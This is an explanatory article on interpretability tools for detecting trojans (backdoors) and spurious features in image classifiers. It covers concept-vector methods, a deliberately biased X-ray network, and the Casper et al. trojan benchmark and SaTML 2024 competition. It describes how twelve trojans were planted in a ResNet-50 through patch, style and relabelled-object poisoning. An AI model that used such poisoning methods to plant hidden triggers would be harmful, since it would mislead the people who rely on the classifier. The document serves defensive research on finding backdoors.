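Entanglement is a particular problem for debugging because spurious features usually appear with the label. Suppose 90% of tagged X-rays come from patients with a disease. A vector trained to separate tagged X-rays from random ones could point partly towards the disease, and "tag" could then have a high TCAV score even in a network that ignores tags. Using tagged and untagged X-rays with the same share of sick patients should reduce the problem, but this requires knowing which patients are sick.

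Nicolson, Schut and colleagues found that the choice of comparison pictures affected the accuracy of concept detectors for a skin-cancer model. Detectors for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison pictures were random, and 60–75% accurate when experts had marked the pictures as lacking the concept. Detectors for possible spurious features, such as rulers and dark corners, were 80–90% accurate, probably because these features are visually simpler. The higher accuracy helps anyone looking for such features, but it makes a fair comparison with the medical concepts difficult.

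The result can also depend on the layer. In a standard ImageNet network, results from a late layer suggested that stripes counted towards "tiger" and "leopard", while results from earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. For 14% of the pairs of class and concept that the researchers tried on this network, the direction of the effect in at least a quarter of the layers differed from its direction in the others. They advise building vectors for several layers.

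Finally, the yes-or-no vote can make a score unstable. If the sensitivity for a picture is 0.01 in one run and −0.01 in the next, its vote flips from 1 to 0. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that more example pictures may not help when a concept's real effect is close to zero, because the vector stabilizes but the sign of the sensitivity stays random. The paper replaces the vote with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and α controls the curve's steepness. With α = 10, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.54 and 0.46, and a sensitivity of 0.5 counts as almost 1.

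Researchers disagree about how to use a limited number of pictures. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) recommends spreading a modest number of random pictures over several independent runs. Schnoor and colleagues argue for using them all to compute one vector and using the smooth score. The choice probably matters little for a strong trojan, since the instability is greatest for concepts with almost no effect.

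### Typing a phrase instead

Collecting pictures to test each suspected concept is slow, and in medicine an expert may have to label them. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) uses CLIP to make a concept vector from a phrase alone. CLIP can turn "a fork" into a list of numbers, but the classifier's activations form a different space and may have a different number of dimensions, so the method has to translate between the two.

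It trains two linear maps. The map h turns a CLIP embedding into activations of the classifier, and g does the reverse. For a picture x, let e(x) be its CLIP embedding and a(x) its activations in the classifier. The reconstruction loss is

‖h(e(x)) − a(x)‖² + ‖g(a(x)) − e(x)‖².

It is small when each map turns one model's description of a picture into the other model's description of the same picture.

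This loss cannot include text, because the classifier cannot read and so has no activations for a phrase. A second loss, the cycle loss, requires a description to survive a round trip. With e(t) as the CLIP embedding of a text t, it is

‖h(g(a(x))) − a(x)‖ + ‖g(h(e(x))) − e(x)‖ + ‖g(h(e(t))) − e(t)‖.

The last term adds text to the training. It does not guarantee that "fork" is mapped to the same place as pictures of forks, since a phrase could be mapped to the wrong place and still be recovered when mapped back. This is a real risk because CLIP places text and pictures in somewhat separate regions of its shared space.

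Once the maps are trained, the vector for a phrase c is

v_c = h(CLIP(c)),

and the sensitivity is again the gradient of the class score times v_c.

An investigator who works at the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, doesn't need any pictures. Each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant, so its gradient with respect to those activations is the list of weights, which is the same for every picture. At an earlier layer, the non-linear functions in between would make the gradient depend on the picture, so the investigator would have to average over many pictures.

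Here is an invented example with three activations. Suppose that "fork" has the vector v_c = (0.6, 0.8, 0). In the suspect model the gradient of the "cicada" score is (0.5, 1.0, −0.2), so the sensitivity is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 + 0 × (−0.2) = 1.10.

In the clean model, the gradient is (0.5, 0.1, −0.2), which gives 0.30 + 0.08 + 0 = 0.38. All of the difference comes from the second activation, which has ten times the weight in the suspect model. That would be a good reason to test the suspect model on photographs with forks pasted into them.

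The example simplifies by using the same v_c for both models, which makes sense only if their activations mean the same thing. Separately trained networks may use their second activation for different things, so each model needs its own h. The sizes of the sensitivities are then hard to compare directly, so it is safer to rank many phrases within each model and see which ones rank higher in one model than in the other.

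Testing another phrase takes one pass through CLIP's text encoder, one multiplication by h and one by the gradient. An investigator can therefore try ideas as they occur, or rank thousands of phrases and look for any that seem out of place. For an ordinary ImageNet network, Nicolson, Gal and Noble had a language model list things associated with each class. The ten highest-ranked phrases for "bullfrog" were all frogs, toads and turtles, which suggests that the translation works roughly as intended. The ranking doesn't show that adding a turtle to a picture would make the network label it "bullfrog", because things that look alike produce similar activations.

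Other methods use CLIP's knowledge without translating the phrase directly. In *LG-CAV*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) use CLIP to score how well a phrase fits each of 1,000 pictures, then look for a direction in the classifier's activations that reproduces the scores. In a test with ten positive and ten negative example pictures per concept, the resulting vectors detected the concept with 77.5% accuracy in one network, against 68.9% for ordinary CAVs. Without an adjustment for the different ranges of similarity in the two models, accuracy was 67.2%, lower than for ordinary CAVs. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applies a similar method to models that process both pictures and text, using linear regression to predict the scores from the models' activations.

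Like DEXTER's prompts, these methods cover only triggers that words can describe. They also give a vector and a score to phrases that CLIP encodes incorrectly. Trojans that work only on one source class may be harder to find too. If the network has an activation for "yellow square on a stop sign", the vector for "yellow square" alone may miss that activation.

### A bias planted in chest X-rays

Nicolson, Gal and Noble tested TextCAVs on a planted spurious feature. They trained two networks on a large public collection of chest X-rays to recognise the absence of any finding and four conditions, including atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. They trained the standard network on the full training set. For the biased network, they removed every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so that every remaining case of atelectasis had a device.

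The researchers used 5,000 sentences drawn at random from the radiologists' reports as the phrases, and embedded them with a version of CLIP trained on biomedical data. They ranked the sentences by sensitivity for each condition, then read and labelled the top 50.

| Result for atelectasis | Standard network | Biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 sentences about support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Share of top 50 relevant to the disease | 0.56 | 0.04 |
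| AUC on the ordinary test set | 0.73 | 0.68 |

A share of 0.04 means that only two of the 50 sentences were related to atelectasis. The top five were all about devices, including one about appropriately positioned breathing and feeding tubes. For the other three conditions and "no finding", the share of relevant sentences changed by at most 0.10, so the change was mostly limited to the label the researchers had tampered with.

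The biased network had an AUC of 0.81 for atelectasis on a test set with the same bias as the training data. A hospital with only such data would have overestimated the network's performance, but the list of sentences would have been a strong hint that something was wrong.

The test conditions favoured TextCAVs, however. The link between disease and device was perfect in the training data, and devices are easy to see on an X-ray. The researchers also knew what they had planted when they labelled the sentences. They tested only one fault in one pair of networks, and nobody outside the team had to find it. TextCAVs took third place in a 2024 competition to find trojans, but the researchers left its use in interactive debugging to future work.

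The standard network's list was also noisy. Thirteen of its 50 sentences mentioned devices, and almost half had no clear link to the disease. Its top five for "no finding" included a sentence about a broken wire in the breastbone. The researchers name three possible sources of this noise but could not tell which was responsible: the network may really use unexpected features, h may translate imperfectly, or the gradients themselves may be noisy. At the penultimate layer, the gradient is just the weights, so gradient noise cannot vary from picture to picture. Imperfect translation therefore seems the more likely technical cause. Someone debugging a model needs to know which source is responsible, because only reliance on unexpected features is a fault in the classifier.

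### Letting the tool propose the features

Even a list of 5,000 phrases can omit a concept the classifier relies on. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) avoid such a list by starting from the network's neurons and asking people what those neurons respond to.

The researchers used a network trained to resist adversarial examples, because such networks produce clearer visualisations. For each ImageNet class, they multiplied each penultimate neuron's average activation on that class by its weight in the class score, and picked the five neurons with the largest products. For example, a neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the score. For each neuron, five crowd workers saw the five pictures of the class that activated it most, each with a heatmap of the responsible area and a copy altered to exaggerate whatever the neuron detected.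 The workers decided whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. The researchers called a feature core if most workers chose the main object, and spurious if most chose either of the other two.

Workers labeled 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs as spurious, spread over 357 classes. The same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, one that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Some votes were close. For a neuron that seemed to respond to mountains behind an Alpine ibex, three workers voted for spurious and two for core. One of the two who voted for core described the focus as the animal's leg and head.

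These labels make it possible to rank the pictures in a class by spuriosity. A picture's spuriosity is the average of its activations on the spurious neurons for its class, each measured in standard deviations from the class average. If an otter picture is 2 standard deviations above average on one such neuron and 1 above on another, its spuriosity is 1.5. Otters in water rank at the top, and otters on land rank at the bottom. The difference in accuracy between the two ends estimates how much a model depends on the feature.

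The researchers measured this gap in 89 models, using the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation pictures for each class. All 89 did 10 to 30 points worse when the spurious features were absent. The gaps for individual classes were also similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.69. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues conclude that these faults depend much more on the training data than on how a model is trained. However, the missing feature may not account for the whole gap, because an otter on land may also be in an unusual pose or partly hidden by grass.

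In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was instead lower when the spurious feature was prominent. For "car wheel", where that feature is a car's metal body, it was 54.2 points lower. The body counts towards "car wheel" but even more towards the various classes of car. Many of these pictures showed several objects, so the ranking also helped to find doubtful labels.

This approach is better at finding faults that come from shared data than at finding trojans. The neurons belong to one reference network, so inspecting them will not reveal a trojan planted in somebody else's network. An investigator could examine the suspect network's own neurons instead, but the visualisations would probably be less clear if that network had no adversarial training. The researchers acknowledge that inspecting only five neurons per class misses weaker dependencies. A crowd worker can tell an otter from water, but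 deciding whether a mark on an X-ray is part of the disease takes medical training.

### Which concepts can the label survive without?

A positive sensitivity means that slightly increasing a concept raises the score, but removing the concept might not change the label. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase concepts from the activations, several at a time, to test whether the label changes.

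Suppose a network labels a picture "wolf" as long as it detects either snow or a long muzzle. In a picture with both, erasing either one alone doesn't change the label, so testing concepts one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Erasing both does change the label. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the label when all the others are removed. Here there are two, {snow} and {muzzle}. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the label while all the others remain, which here is {snow, muzzle}. The abductive explanation {snow} should worry an investigator, because it means that snow is enough for "wolf" even with no sign of the animal.

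The method uses a linear map, much like g in TextCAVs, to take the classifier's activations into CLIP's space. CLIP's text encoder supplies a vector in that space for each concept in a fixed vocabulary. If a concept has unit vector c, the method can erase it from an embedding z by subtracting the part of z that lies along c, which leaves z − (z·c)c. For example, if z is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Real concept vectors overlap, so erasing one concept can disturb others, and the researchers compared three ways of limiting this damage. A second map turns the edited embedding back into activations, which the classifier's final layers use to assign a label.

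There are too many possible sets to search, since 300 concepts have about 10⁹⁰ subsets. Strictly, even checking whether {snow} is sufficient would require testing it with every combination of the other concepts. The researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label, which reduces the check to a single pass through the final layers. They report experimental support for this assumption, but it could fail for a concept that counts against the label. For example, if restoring "collar" changed the prediction from "wolf" to "husky", a set that had passed the check would not be sufficient.

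They tried the method on five classifiers of everyday objects or satellite pictures, looking at groups of images with the same outcome, such as trucks that the network mislabelled. A single image could have hundreds of explanations, but in most groups a set of ten or fewer, which is manageable for a person to read, included at least one for every image. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer explanations did. These figures exclude images for which the method failed even with the whole vocabulary.

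The explanations can be hard to interpret. Canizales and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge whether each concept was relevant to the label, and many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations for satellite pictures of annual crops. The researchers think irrelevant concepts can help detect spurious reasoning, but they also suspect that poor linear maps between models caused some of the implausible results in their weakest models. The crop classifier was CLIP itself, so translation between two models probably doesn't explain "fairy" and "coal". "Coal" might stand for dark soil, or the vector might have little to do with coal. Nobody had planted a fault in these classifiers, so an investigator would have to compare the labels on fields with dark and pale soil to find out.

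## Can crowd workers recognise a trojan from what the tools show?

Crowd workers can recognise trojans to some extent, but they do far better with some triggers than with others. In the benchmark that Casper and colleagues published in 2023, people looked at pictures from synthesis tools and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. When they saw the pictures from all nine tools, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. They chose correctly 81% of the time when the trigger was an everyday object, 58% when it was a sticker and 8% when it was a visual style.

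### Twelve trojans in one network

Casper and colleagues planted all twelve trojans in a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, and chose the target classes at random from ImageNet's 1,000.

Four of the trojans respond to a patch, a sticker of 64 by 64 pixels that covers about 8% of the picture. The researchers pasted patches into one in every 3,000 training pictures and changed the labels. They also varied the patches' colours, added noise and blurred the edges, so that the network could not just learn to react to a sharp outline. Four other trojans respond to a style. The researchers planted these with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the textures and colours of another. The remaining four respond to objects, and for these, as with the fork trojan, the researchers changed only the labels.

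| Trigger | Type | Works on | Wrong label | Success rate | Right answers, all nine tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any picture | Bullfrog | 95.8% | 70% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any picture | Albatross | 93.3% | 73% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% | 55% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% | 35% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any picture | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% | 12% |
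| Elephant skin | Style | Any picture | Ice cream | 100% | 4% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% | 7% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% | 7% |
| Fork | Object | Any picture | Cicada | 30.8% | 88% |
| Apple | Object | Any picture | Bucket | 38.7% | 94% |
| Sandwich | Object | Any picture | Cellphone | 37.2% | 96% |
| Donut | Object | Any picture | Spoonbill | 42.8% | 45% |

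The success rate is the share of validation pictures with the trigger that the network mislabels. These figures come from the final version of the paper. The earlier version, *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), reported success rates of at least 50% for three of the four object trojans.

The network's accuracy on clean validation pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points. Sampling error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures is only about 0.2 points, so anyone who knew the original network's score could have noticed that something had changed, though not what. Part of the fall may come from four other object trojans in the same network, which the researchers kept secret for a later competition.

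### Ten surveys of 100 people

For each trojan, the researchers made 100 pictures with each tool and kept the ten that best met the tool's own objective. They ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine tools and one with the pictures from all of them. A different group of 100 contractors took each one. Each survey had one question per trojan, plus one with an obvious answer to screen out people who were not paying attention. People chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning, to make the choice moderately difficult.

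The table below averages the published scores by type of trigger.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| Patches from altering BigGAN's internal values | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patches from a fine-tuned generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE (natural photographs) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Output neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
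| Adversarial patches (pixels) | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Output neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |

The two Fourier methods were no better than guessing. The highest score, 49%, came from the combination of tools, although Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, call it the result of the best method in the earlier study. The best single tool scored 47%. The difference, about 1.3 points before rounding, was not statistically significant, and the combination did better than that tool on six trojans and worse on the other six.

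For each of the twelve trojans, people did better with at least one tool alone than with all nine together. The smiley was recognised by 97% of people from the CPPN pictures of the output neuron, but by only 70% of those who saw the output of all nine tools. For the donut, the rates were 86% with the fine-tuned generator alone and 45% with all nine. Taking the best tool for each trojan would give an average of 72%. That figure is too optimistic, because nobody could choose the tools this way without knowing the triggers, and choosing afterwards favours lucky scores. With 100 people per survey, the standard error of a single score can reach 5 percentage points.

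Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that useful pictures often existed and that the others distracted people from them. Casper and colleagues conclude that investigators should build a toolbox instead of looking for one perfect method. That seems right, but looking at each tool's pictures separately may work better than looking at them all together. The surveys did not test this.

### Why did people recognise objects most often?

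A high success rate evidently does not make a trigger easy to recognise. People recognised the object trojans most often, although these were the least reliable, working on 31% to 43% of pictures. Only 4% of people recognised the elephant-skin trojan, which worked every time.

The format of the answer options may explain part of this. The options were words for object trojans and pictures for patch and style trojans. Someone who sees a vaguely fork-like shape can match it to the word "fork", whichever fork it resembles. A picture is more specific, so a badly drawn strawberry may look no more like the strawberry in the options than like another red object.

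The word lists also varied in difficulty. For the fork, the other options were a car, an oven, a refrigerator, a bowl, a laptop, a faucet and a stapler, none of which has tines. For the donut, all eight options were baked goods, which may be why the combined score was only 45%. But the sandwich's list also included other foods, such as pizza and nachos, and 96% of people got it right.

The answer format cannot fully explain the differences in recognition. The options were pictures for both patch and style trojans, yet people recognised patch trojans about eight times as often as style trojans. If words simply made a question easier, people should also have recognised object trojans more often than patch trojans with every tool, but they did so with only four of the nine. For example, with adversarial patches made directly from pixels, people recognised 25% of object trojans and 48% of patch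 trojans.

The large advantage for objects appears in the three tools that use BigGAN, including SNAFUE. BigGAN was trained to draw realistic things, so it is better suited to finding a sandwich than a flat green star. This seems to me the more likely explanation for the advantage. Word options may also have helped once the pictures were recognisable, but the two effects cannot be separated using the published scores because the format of the options always changed with the type of trigger. Showing word options to half of the participants and picture options to the other half, for the same trigger, would separate them.

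Most of the tools optimise a patch, but a style trojan's trigger changes the whole image. Casper and colleagues let TABOR alter the whole image for these trojans, but this did not produce recognisable textures. TABOR also does little better than guessing even at detecting similar trojans. Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 53% for trojans triggered by an image filter.

With all nine tools, people gave 30 right answers out of 400 on the style trojans. Random guessing would have given about 50, so the pictures seem to have led people towards wrong options. According to the competition report, the failure on styles may persist because current tools cannot reconstruct them or because crowd workers cannot recognise them from any such picture.

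### What does a right answer show?

The highest score by any tool on a style trojan was TABOR's 45% for jellybeans. This is not good evidence that TABOR found the trigger. Its pictures look like noise, and their small coloured specks look a bit like jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that the pictures happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones.

Something similar seems to have happened with FEUD, a competition entry that Reese and colleagues describe. FEUD synthesises a trigger, has a model write a caption for it, and uses the caption and a diffusion model to make clearer pictures. The caption for the jellybean trojan described a dog in a basket with a cake, but 27% of people still chose jellybeans, more than twice the chance rate.

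The chance rate of 12.5% is therefore a poor baseline, because it assumes that people shown useless pictures choose evenly among the options. A better baseline would come from running the same tools on a clean model and asking people the same questions. If 40% of them still chose jellybeans, TABOR's 45% would be little evidence that its pictures revealed the trojan. None of the ten surveys included such a comparison. The problem is most serious for low and middling scores, since coincidence can't plausibly explain 98% of people choosing "fork".

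Guessing also inflates the scores of tools that do work. Suppose that a share p of people recognise the trigger and the rest guess evenly among eight options. The score is then

p + (1 − p)/8.

A score of 49% implies that about 42% of people recognised the trigger, if the rest guessed at random among all eight options. But people can often rule out some options. Someone who sees only "food" in the pictures for the apple trojan can discard the bush, the bottle, the goat, the clouds and the shoes, leaving apple, lettuce and berries. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger could rule out half of the options, a score of 49% would mean that only 32% had recognised it.

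More importantly, people can pick an answer from the list that they would never have thought of themselves. For example, they can see the word "fork" and then notice that the shapes fit. Someone debugging a real network has to name the feature without a list. The surveys did not test this, so they cannot show how often people would succeed. Entrants in the 2024 competition did have to name four triggers without a list, but they were researchers who could use any method, not crowd workers looking at ten pictures.

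Casper and colleagues also helped the tools by running them on the known target class and, where a trojan needed one, on pictures of the known source class. An investigator who did not know the target would have to check all 1,000 classes, or 10,000 pictures per tool at ten pictures per class. Most of these pictures would belong to classes without a trojan, and some of those would look odd anyway. The surveys had no questions about clean classes, so they don't measure the rate of false alarms.

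Workers can also choose "fork" just because the pictures look like a fork to them, without working out that forks make the network output "cicada". This matters less in practice, because an investigator who has thought of forks can test them on new pictures.

### Is a planted trojan easier to find than a natural fault?

Casper and colleagues think that planted trojans may be much easier to find than natural faults, since networks tend to learn trojans so strongly. Partly for this reason, they say it is unclear how much failure on the benchmark should count against a tool. I find this hard to follow, because if real faults are harder to find than planted ones, a tool that cannot find the planted ones should worry us more. The 2024 report calls the benchmark "a basic sanity check", which fits the argument better, because a tool ought to pass it, but passing does not show that the tool will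 work on natural faults.

Some evidence from language models suggests that weaker links can make trojans much harder to detect, but not always. Reese and colleagues tested automatic detectors on trojans that fired too rarely to qualify for the programme's official test sets. On question-answering models, most detectors did only slightly worse, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. In a later round with larger language models, the four best detectors had perfect scores on the official set but did worse on a small set of models with weaker trojans. In the worst case, performance fell to roughly the level of guessing.

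Natural faults may in one respect be easier to find than trojans, because people can also use common sense and the classifier's real mistakes. The link between microwaves and kitchen countertops makes sense once somebody suggests it, and ordinary photographs contain plenty of examples. The link between a cicada and a fork is arbitrary, and the benchmark measures whether people can recognise such a link from pictures alone.

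### Saliency maps on pictures that contain the trigger

Saliency maps cannot reveal an unseen trigger, so Casper and colleagues used an easier test. They pasted the patch triggers into 100 pictures and checked whether 16 saliency methods highlighted the patch. They did this for both the ResNet-50 and an older design, VGG-19, with the same patch trojans.

They scored each map by its correlation with a grid that has 1 where the patch is and 0 everywhere else, so a perfect map scores 1. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. A map that scores no higher than the edge detector may contain little information about what the network is doing.

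Only six of the 16 methods beat the edge detector on average, and five of those did so only modestly. The exception was occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes. Covering the smiley should stop the network from classifying the picture as a bullfrog, so the method highlights the smiley.

Five of the six methods that alter the picture beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the ten that use gradients. The test may partly explain this difference, because a compact sticker is an ideal target for occlusion. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion has trouble with small features, large features and sets of features, so its success may not extend to other faults.

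The scoring is also strict. A map that highlights one tenth of the patch and nothing else has a correlation of only about 0.30 with the footprint, although a person would immediately see where to look. The comparison also depends on the measure. The earlier version of the paper used the average per-pixel difference between the map and the footprint. By that measure, most methods usually beat the edge detector but almost always lost to a blank map. Occlusion did best by both measures.

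On the project page, Casper and colleagues add that weak results here do not necessarily make the methods useless. Nobody showed these maps to people, so the results are not directly comparable with the survey scores. But an investigator who already had many pictures with smileys on them, all labelled "bullfrog", could probably spot the trojan without a map.

### Can software take the place of the crowd?

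Surveying 1,000 people is slow and expensive, so Casper and colleagues also gave the questions to CLIP. They compared CLIP's embedding of each synthetic picture with its embeddings of the eight options, and used a softmax to turn the similarities into confidences. For most tools, the score was CLIP's confidence in the right option, averaged over the ten pictures.

CLIP did much worse than people. Its mean scores ranged from 6% to 21% across the tools, while people's ranged from 12% to 47%. On the fork trojan, CLIP's confidence in the right answer never exceeded 5%, although 98% of people recognised the fork from the best set of pictures.

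The comparison is a little unfair to CLIP because it measures CLIP's confidence rather than its accuracy. If CLIP gave 30% to the correct answer, "fork", and 10% to each of the other seven options, it would choose correctly every time but score only 30%. But an option given 5% can't be CLIP's top choice, since the highest of eight confidences must be at least 12.5%. CLIP may do poorly here because the distorted synthetic pictures are too different from the ordinary internet images it learned from.

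The researchers also tried to interpret SNAFUE's photographs automatically. One model captioned each photograph, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) summarised what the captions had in common. This worked for sets of cats or children but failed when the common feature was a pattern. For example, ChatGPT found no clear theme for a set of objects with parallel bars.

Later attempts have gone better on other tasks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated a test in which people see one set of pictures that activate a unit strongly and another set that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new photographs activates it more. Their software decides by comparing each photograph with the two sets, using a similarity measure that other researchers had tuned to match human judgements.

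The software's scores correlated with human scores at 0.98 when averaged over whole models and at 0.80 for single units. Noise in the human scores limits the single-unit correlation to about 0.82, so there was little room for improvement. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the software to pick out units that people should find especially easy or hard, and a new study with 236 participants confirmed the predictions. The task is simpler than naming a trigger, though, because the software only has to match photographs to other pictures, without working out what they have in common.

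Current multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text, can also give a description. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, used 14 of them in place of the participants in five earlier studies of explanations, none about trojans. They compared how models and people ranked the explanations, not the scores themselves. Two explanations keep their order if the model's errors on them differ by less than the gap between their human scores. Suppose a model scores the best single tool in the trojan benchmark 15 points too low and the CPPN pictures of the output neuron 8 points too low. The errors differ by 7 points and the human scores by 10, so the model still ranks the best tool higher. The same difference in errors could reverse the order of the combination and the best tool, whose human scores are about one point apart.

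The results varied. In a study where health workers used explanations to improve a classifier, 12 of the 14 models tended towards the human ranking, but the evidence was clear for only five. Kenny and colleagues recommend using such models alongside user tests, not in place of them. For trojans, researchers could use a model to discard tools whose pictures are hopeless before paying for a survey.

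### Has later work replaced the benchmark?

The 2024 competition reused the same network, twelve trojans and eight-option questions, so its scores are comparable with those above. They also share the format's weaknesses, including the lack of a comparison with a clean model.

Other researchers have asked participants to describe what they see in their own words instead of choosing from a list of options. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models looked at sets of synthetic pictures for 100 features found inside a network, without knowing which method had made each set. They described what the pictures had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The researchers then used CLIP's text embeddings to measure how closely the descriptions agreed.

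This removes the hints that a list provides, but nobody had planted the features, so the descriptions could not be checked against a right answer. Six raters could all write "metal cutlery" because the generator tends to draw spoons. A study that combined free descriptions with planted trojans and included some clean classes would come closer to measuring what an investigator has to do.

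## What did the 2024 competition add?

The 2024 competition tested whether anyone could name a trigger without a list of options, which the surveys had not done. Five entrants each guessed four secret triggers, and 15 of their 20 guesses were right. The competition also repeated the survey of crowd workers with new tools, one of which beat the record of 49%.

### Two challenges

Casper and colleagues ran the SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition from September 2023 to March 2024. SaTML is a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and CNNs (convolutional neural networks) are a common design for image classifiers, including the ResNet-50 in which they had planted the twelve trojans. The main challenge offered $4,000 for helping crowd workers recognise those trojans more than 49% of the time. The rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* required entrants to submit ten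 machine-made pictures or captions for each trojan, with code to reproduce them. The organisers then surveyed 100 contractors, who chose from eight options as before.

The same network contained four more object trojans, whose triggers the organisers kept secret. Entrants could use any method to find the triggers and had one guess at each. Those who identified a trigger correctly split $1,000 for it. All entrants knew the four target classes (lawn mower, drum, coho salmon and punching bag) and that each trigger was an everyday object. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar network usually wouldn't have either piece of information.

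The survey tested whether people unfamiliar with these tools could match a tool's output to one of eight options, while the secret challenge tested whether experienced users could identify the trigger without a list of options. Challenge participants could run a tool many times, combine it with others, and test a guess on new images before submitting it.

The secret challenge was also harder to tune for. As Reese and colleagues note, entrants knew the twelve original triggers in advance, so they could adjust a tool until its pictures for those trojans looked right. The code requirement kept entrants from drawing a trigger such as a fork by hand, but they could still choose settings that happened to produce one.

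### Finding the fork instead of the insect

A search that maximises the "cicada" score can return wings instead of a fork. Each of the new tools dealt with this differently.

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) try to generate images that a network processes much as it processes photographs. Their method first adjusts a random image until the network assigns every class about the same probability. It then changes the pixels directly to raise one class's score, while lightly penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and applying random transformations such as shifts and rotations. It uses neither the Fourier form nor a generator. Because these constraints are weak, the images are harder to interpret but should be more faithful to the classifier.

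They checked the result by comparing each picture's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of the same class. The measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 when the neurons have the same order of activation for both inputs. In a small ResNet, their pictures averaged 0.54 over 11 classes, while individual photographs averaged 0.50. For the Alaskan malamute, a sled dog, their picture scored 0.53 and one made with the Fourier form scored 0.22. This partly answers the finding of Geirhos and colleagues that networks process visualisations and photographs differently in most layers.

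This measure matters less for finding trojans. Photographs of cicadas don't contain forks, so a perfect drawing of a fork would probably score badly, while a typical cicada would score well.

Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the raw class score tended to hide subtler features, such as trojans, behind strong natural ones. For the competition they instead maximised a cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes. The competition report doesn't specify the two lists, but an obvious choice would be the activations of the second-to-last layer and the weights that turn them into the class score.

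Suppose that layer has one activation for wings, with a weight of 3 for "cicada", and one for forks, with a weight of 1. An image that produces activations of (12, 0) shows only wings. Its score is 36 and its cosine similarity with the weights is 0.95. An image that produces (9, 3) also shows some fork. Its score is lower, at 30, but its cosine similarity is 1 because its activations are in the same proportion as the weights.

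Tagade and Rumbelow also added a diversity objective, which rewards differences between the pictures in a batch. If several pictures already show wings, another picture of wings is rewarded less than a picture of something new. The pictures still tended to show natural features instead of the trojans. Tagade and Rumbelow think reliable results would probably require larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity term, which could make the method hard to use at scale.

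### Cleaning up a rough patch

FEUD (feature embeddings using diffusion), from a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, makes a rough patch and then has other models interpret it. It works in three stages, for which Moore and Shriver published the code:

1. **Estimate the trigger.** FEUD pastes a small patch, 64 by 64 pixels by default, into pictures and adjusts it to make the target class more likely. It penalises speckle, rewards contrast, and penalises resemblance to five pictures that show the typical features of the target class.
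2. **Describe it.** A program called CLIP Interrogator turns the patch into a sentence. For the fork trojan, the sentence described a fork on a plate.
3. **Refine it.** A diffusion model receives both the patch and the sentence, and redraws the patch as a more realistic picture. Different settings of the diffusion model give different versions.

The penalty in the first stage serves the same purpose as the cosine similarity in Prototype Generation. If the five pictures show cicadas, the search is penalized for producing wings and has to find something else that the classifier labels "cicada". However, five pictures may not cover everything that normally goes with a class, and the later stages cannot detect whether the patch shows a trigger. They sharpen any patch they receive, so they turn a vague patch with a wrong description into a clear picture of something other than the trigger.

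### Choosing patches with a clean network

RFLA-Gen2 came from a team at UNIST, a university in South Korea. It builds on the fine-tuned BigGAN generator in the 2023 benchmark and again uses a term that discourages patches from resembling the target class.

The earlier version had scored 42% overall but only 1% on the fork, so a single training run could evidently go badly wrong. The UNIST team trained the generator several times and chose among the resulting patches, preferring those that gave the network high confidence in the target class. For object triggers, they also looked at how the trojaned network's mistakes differed from a clean network's.

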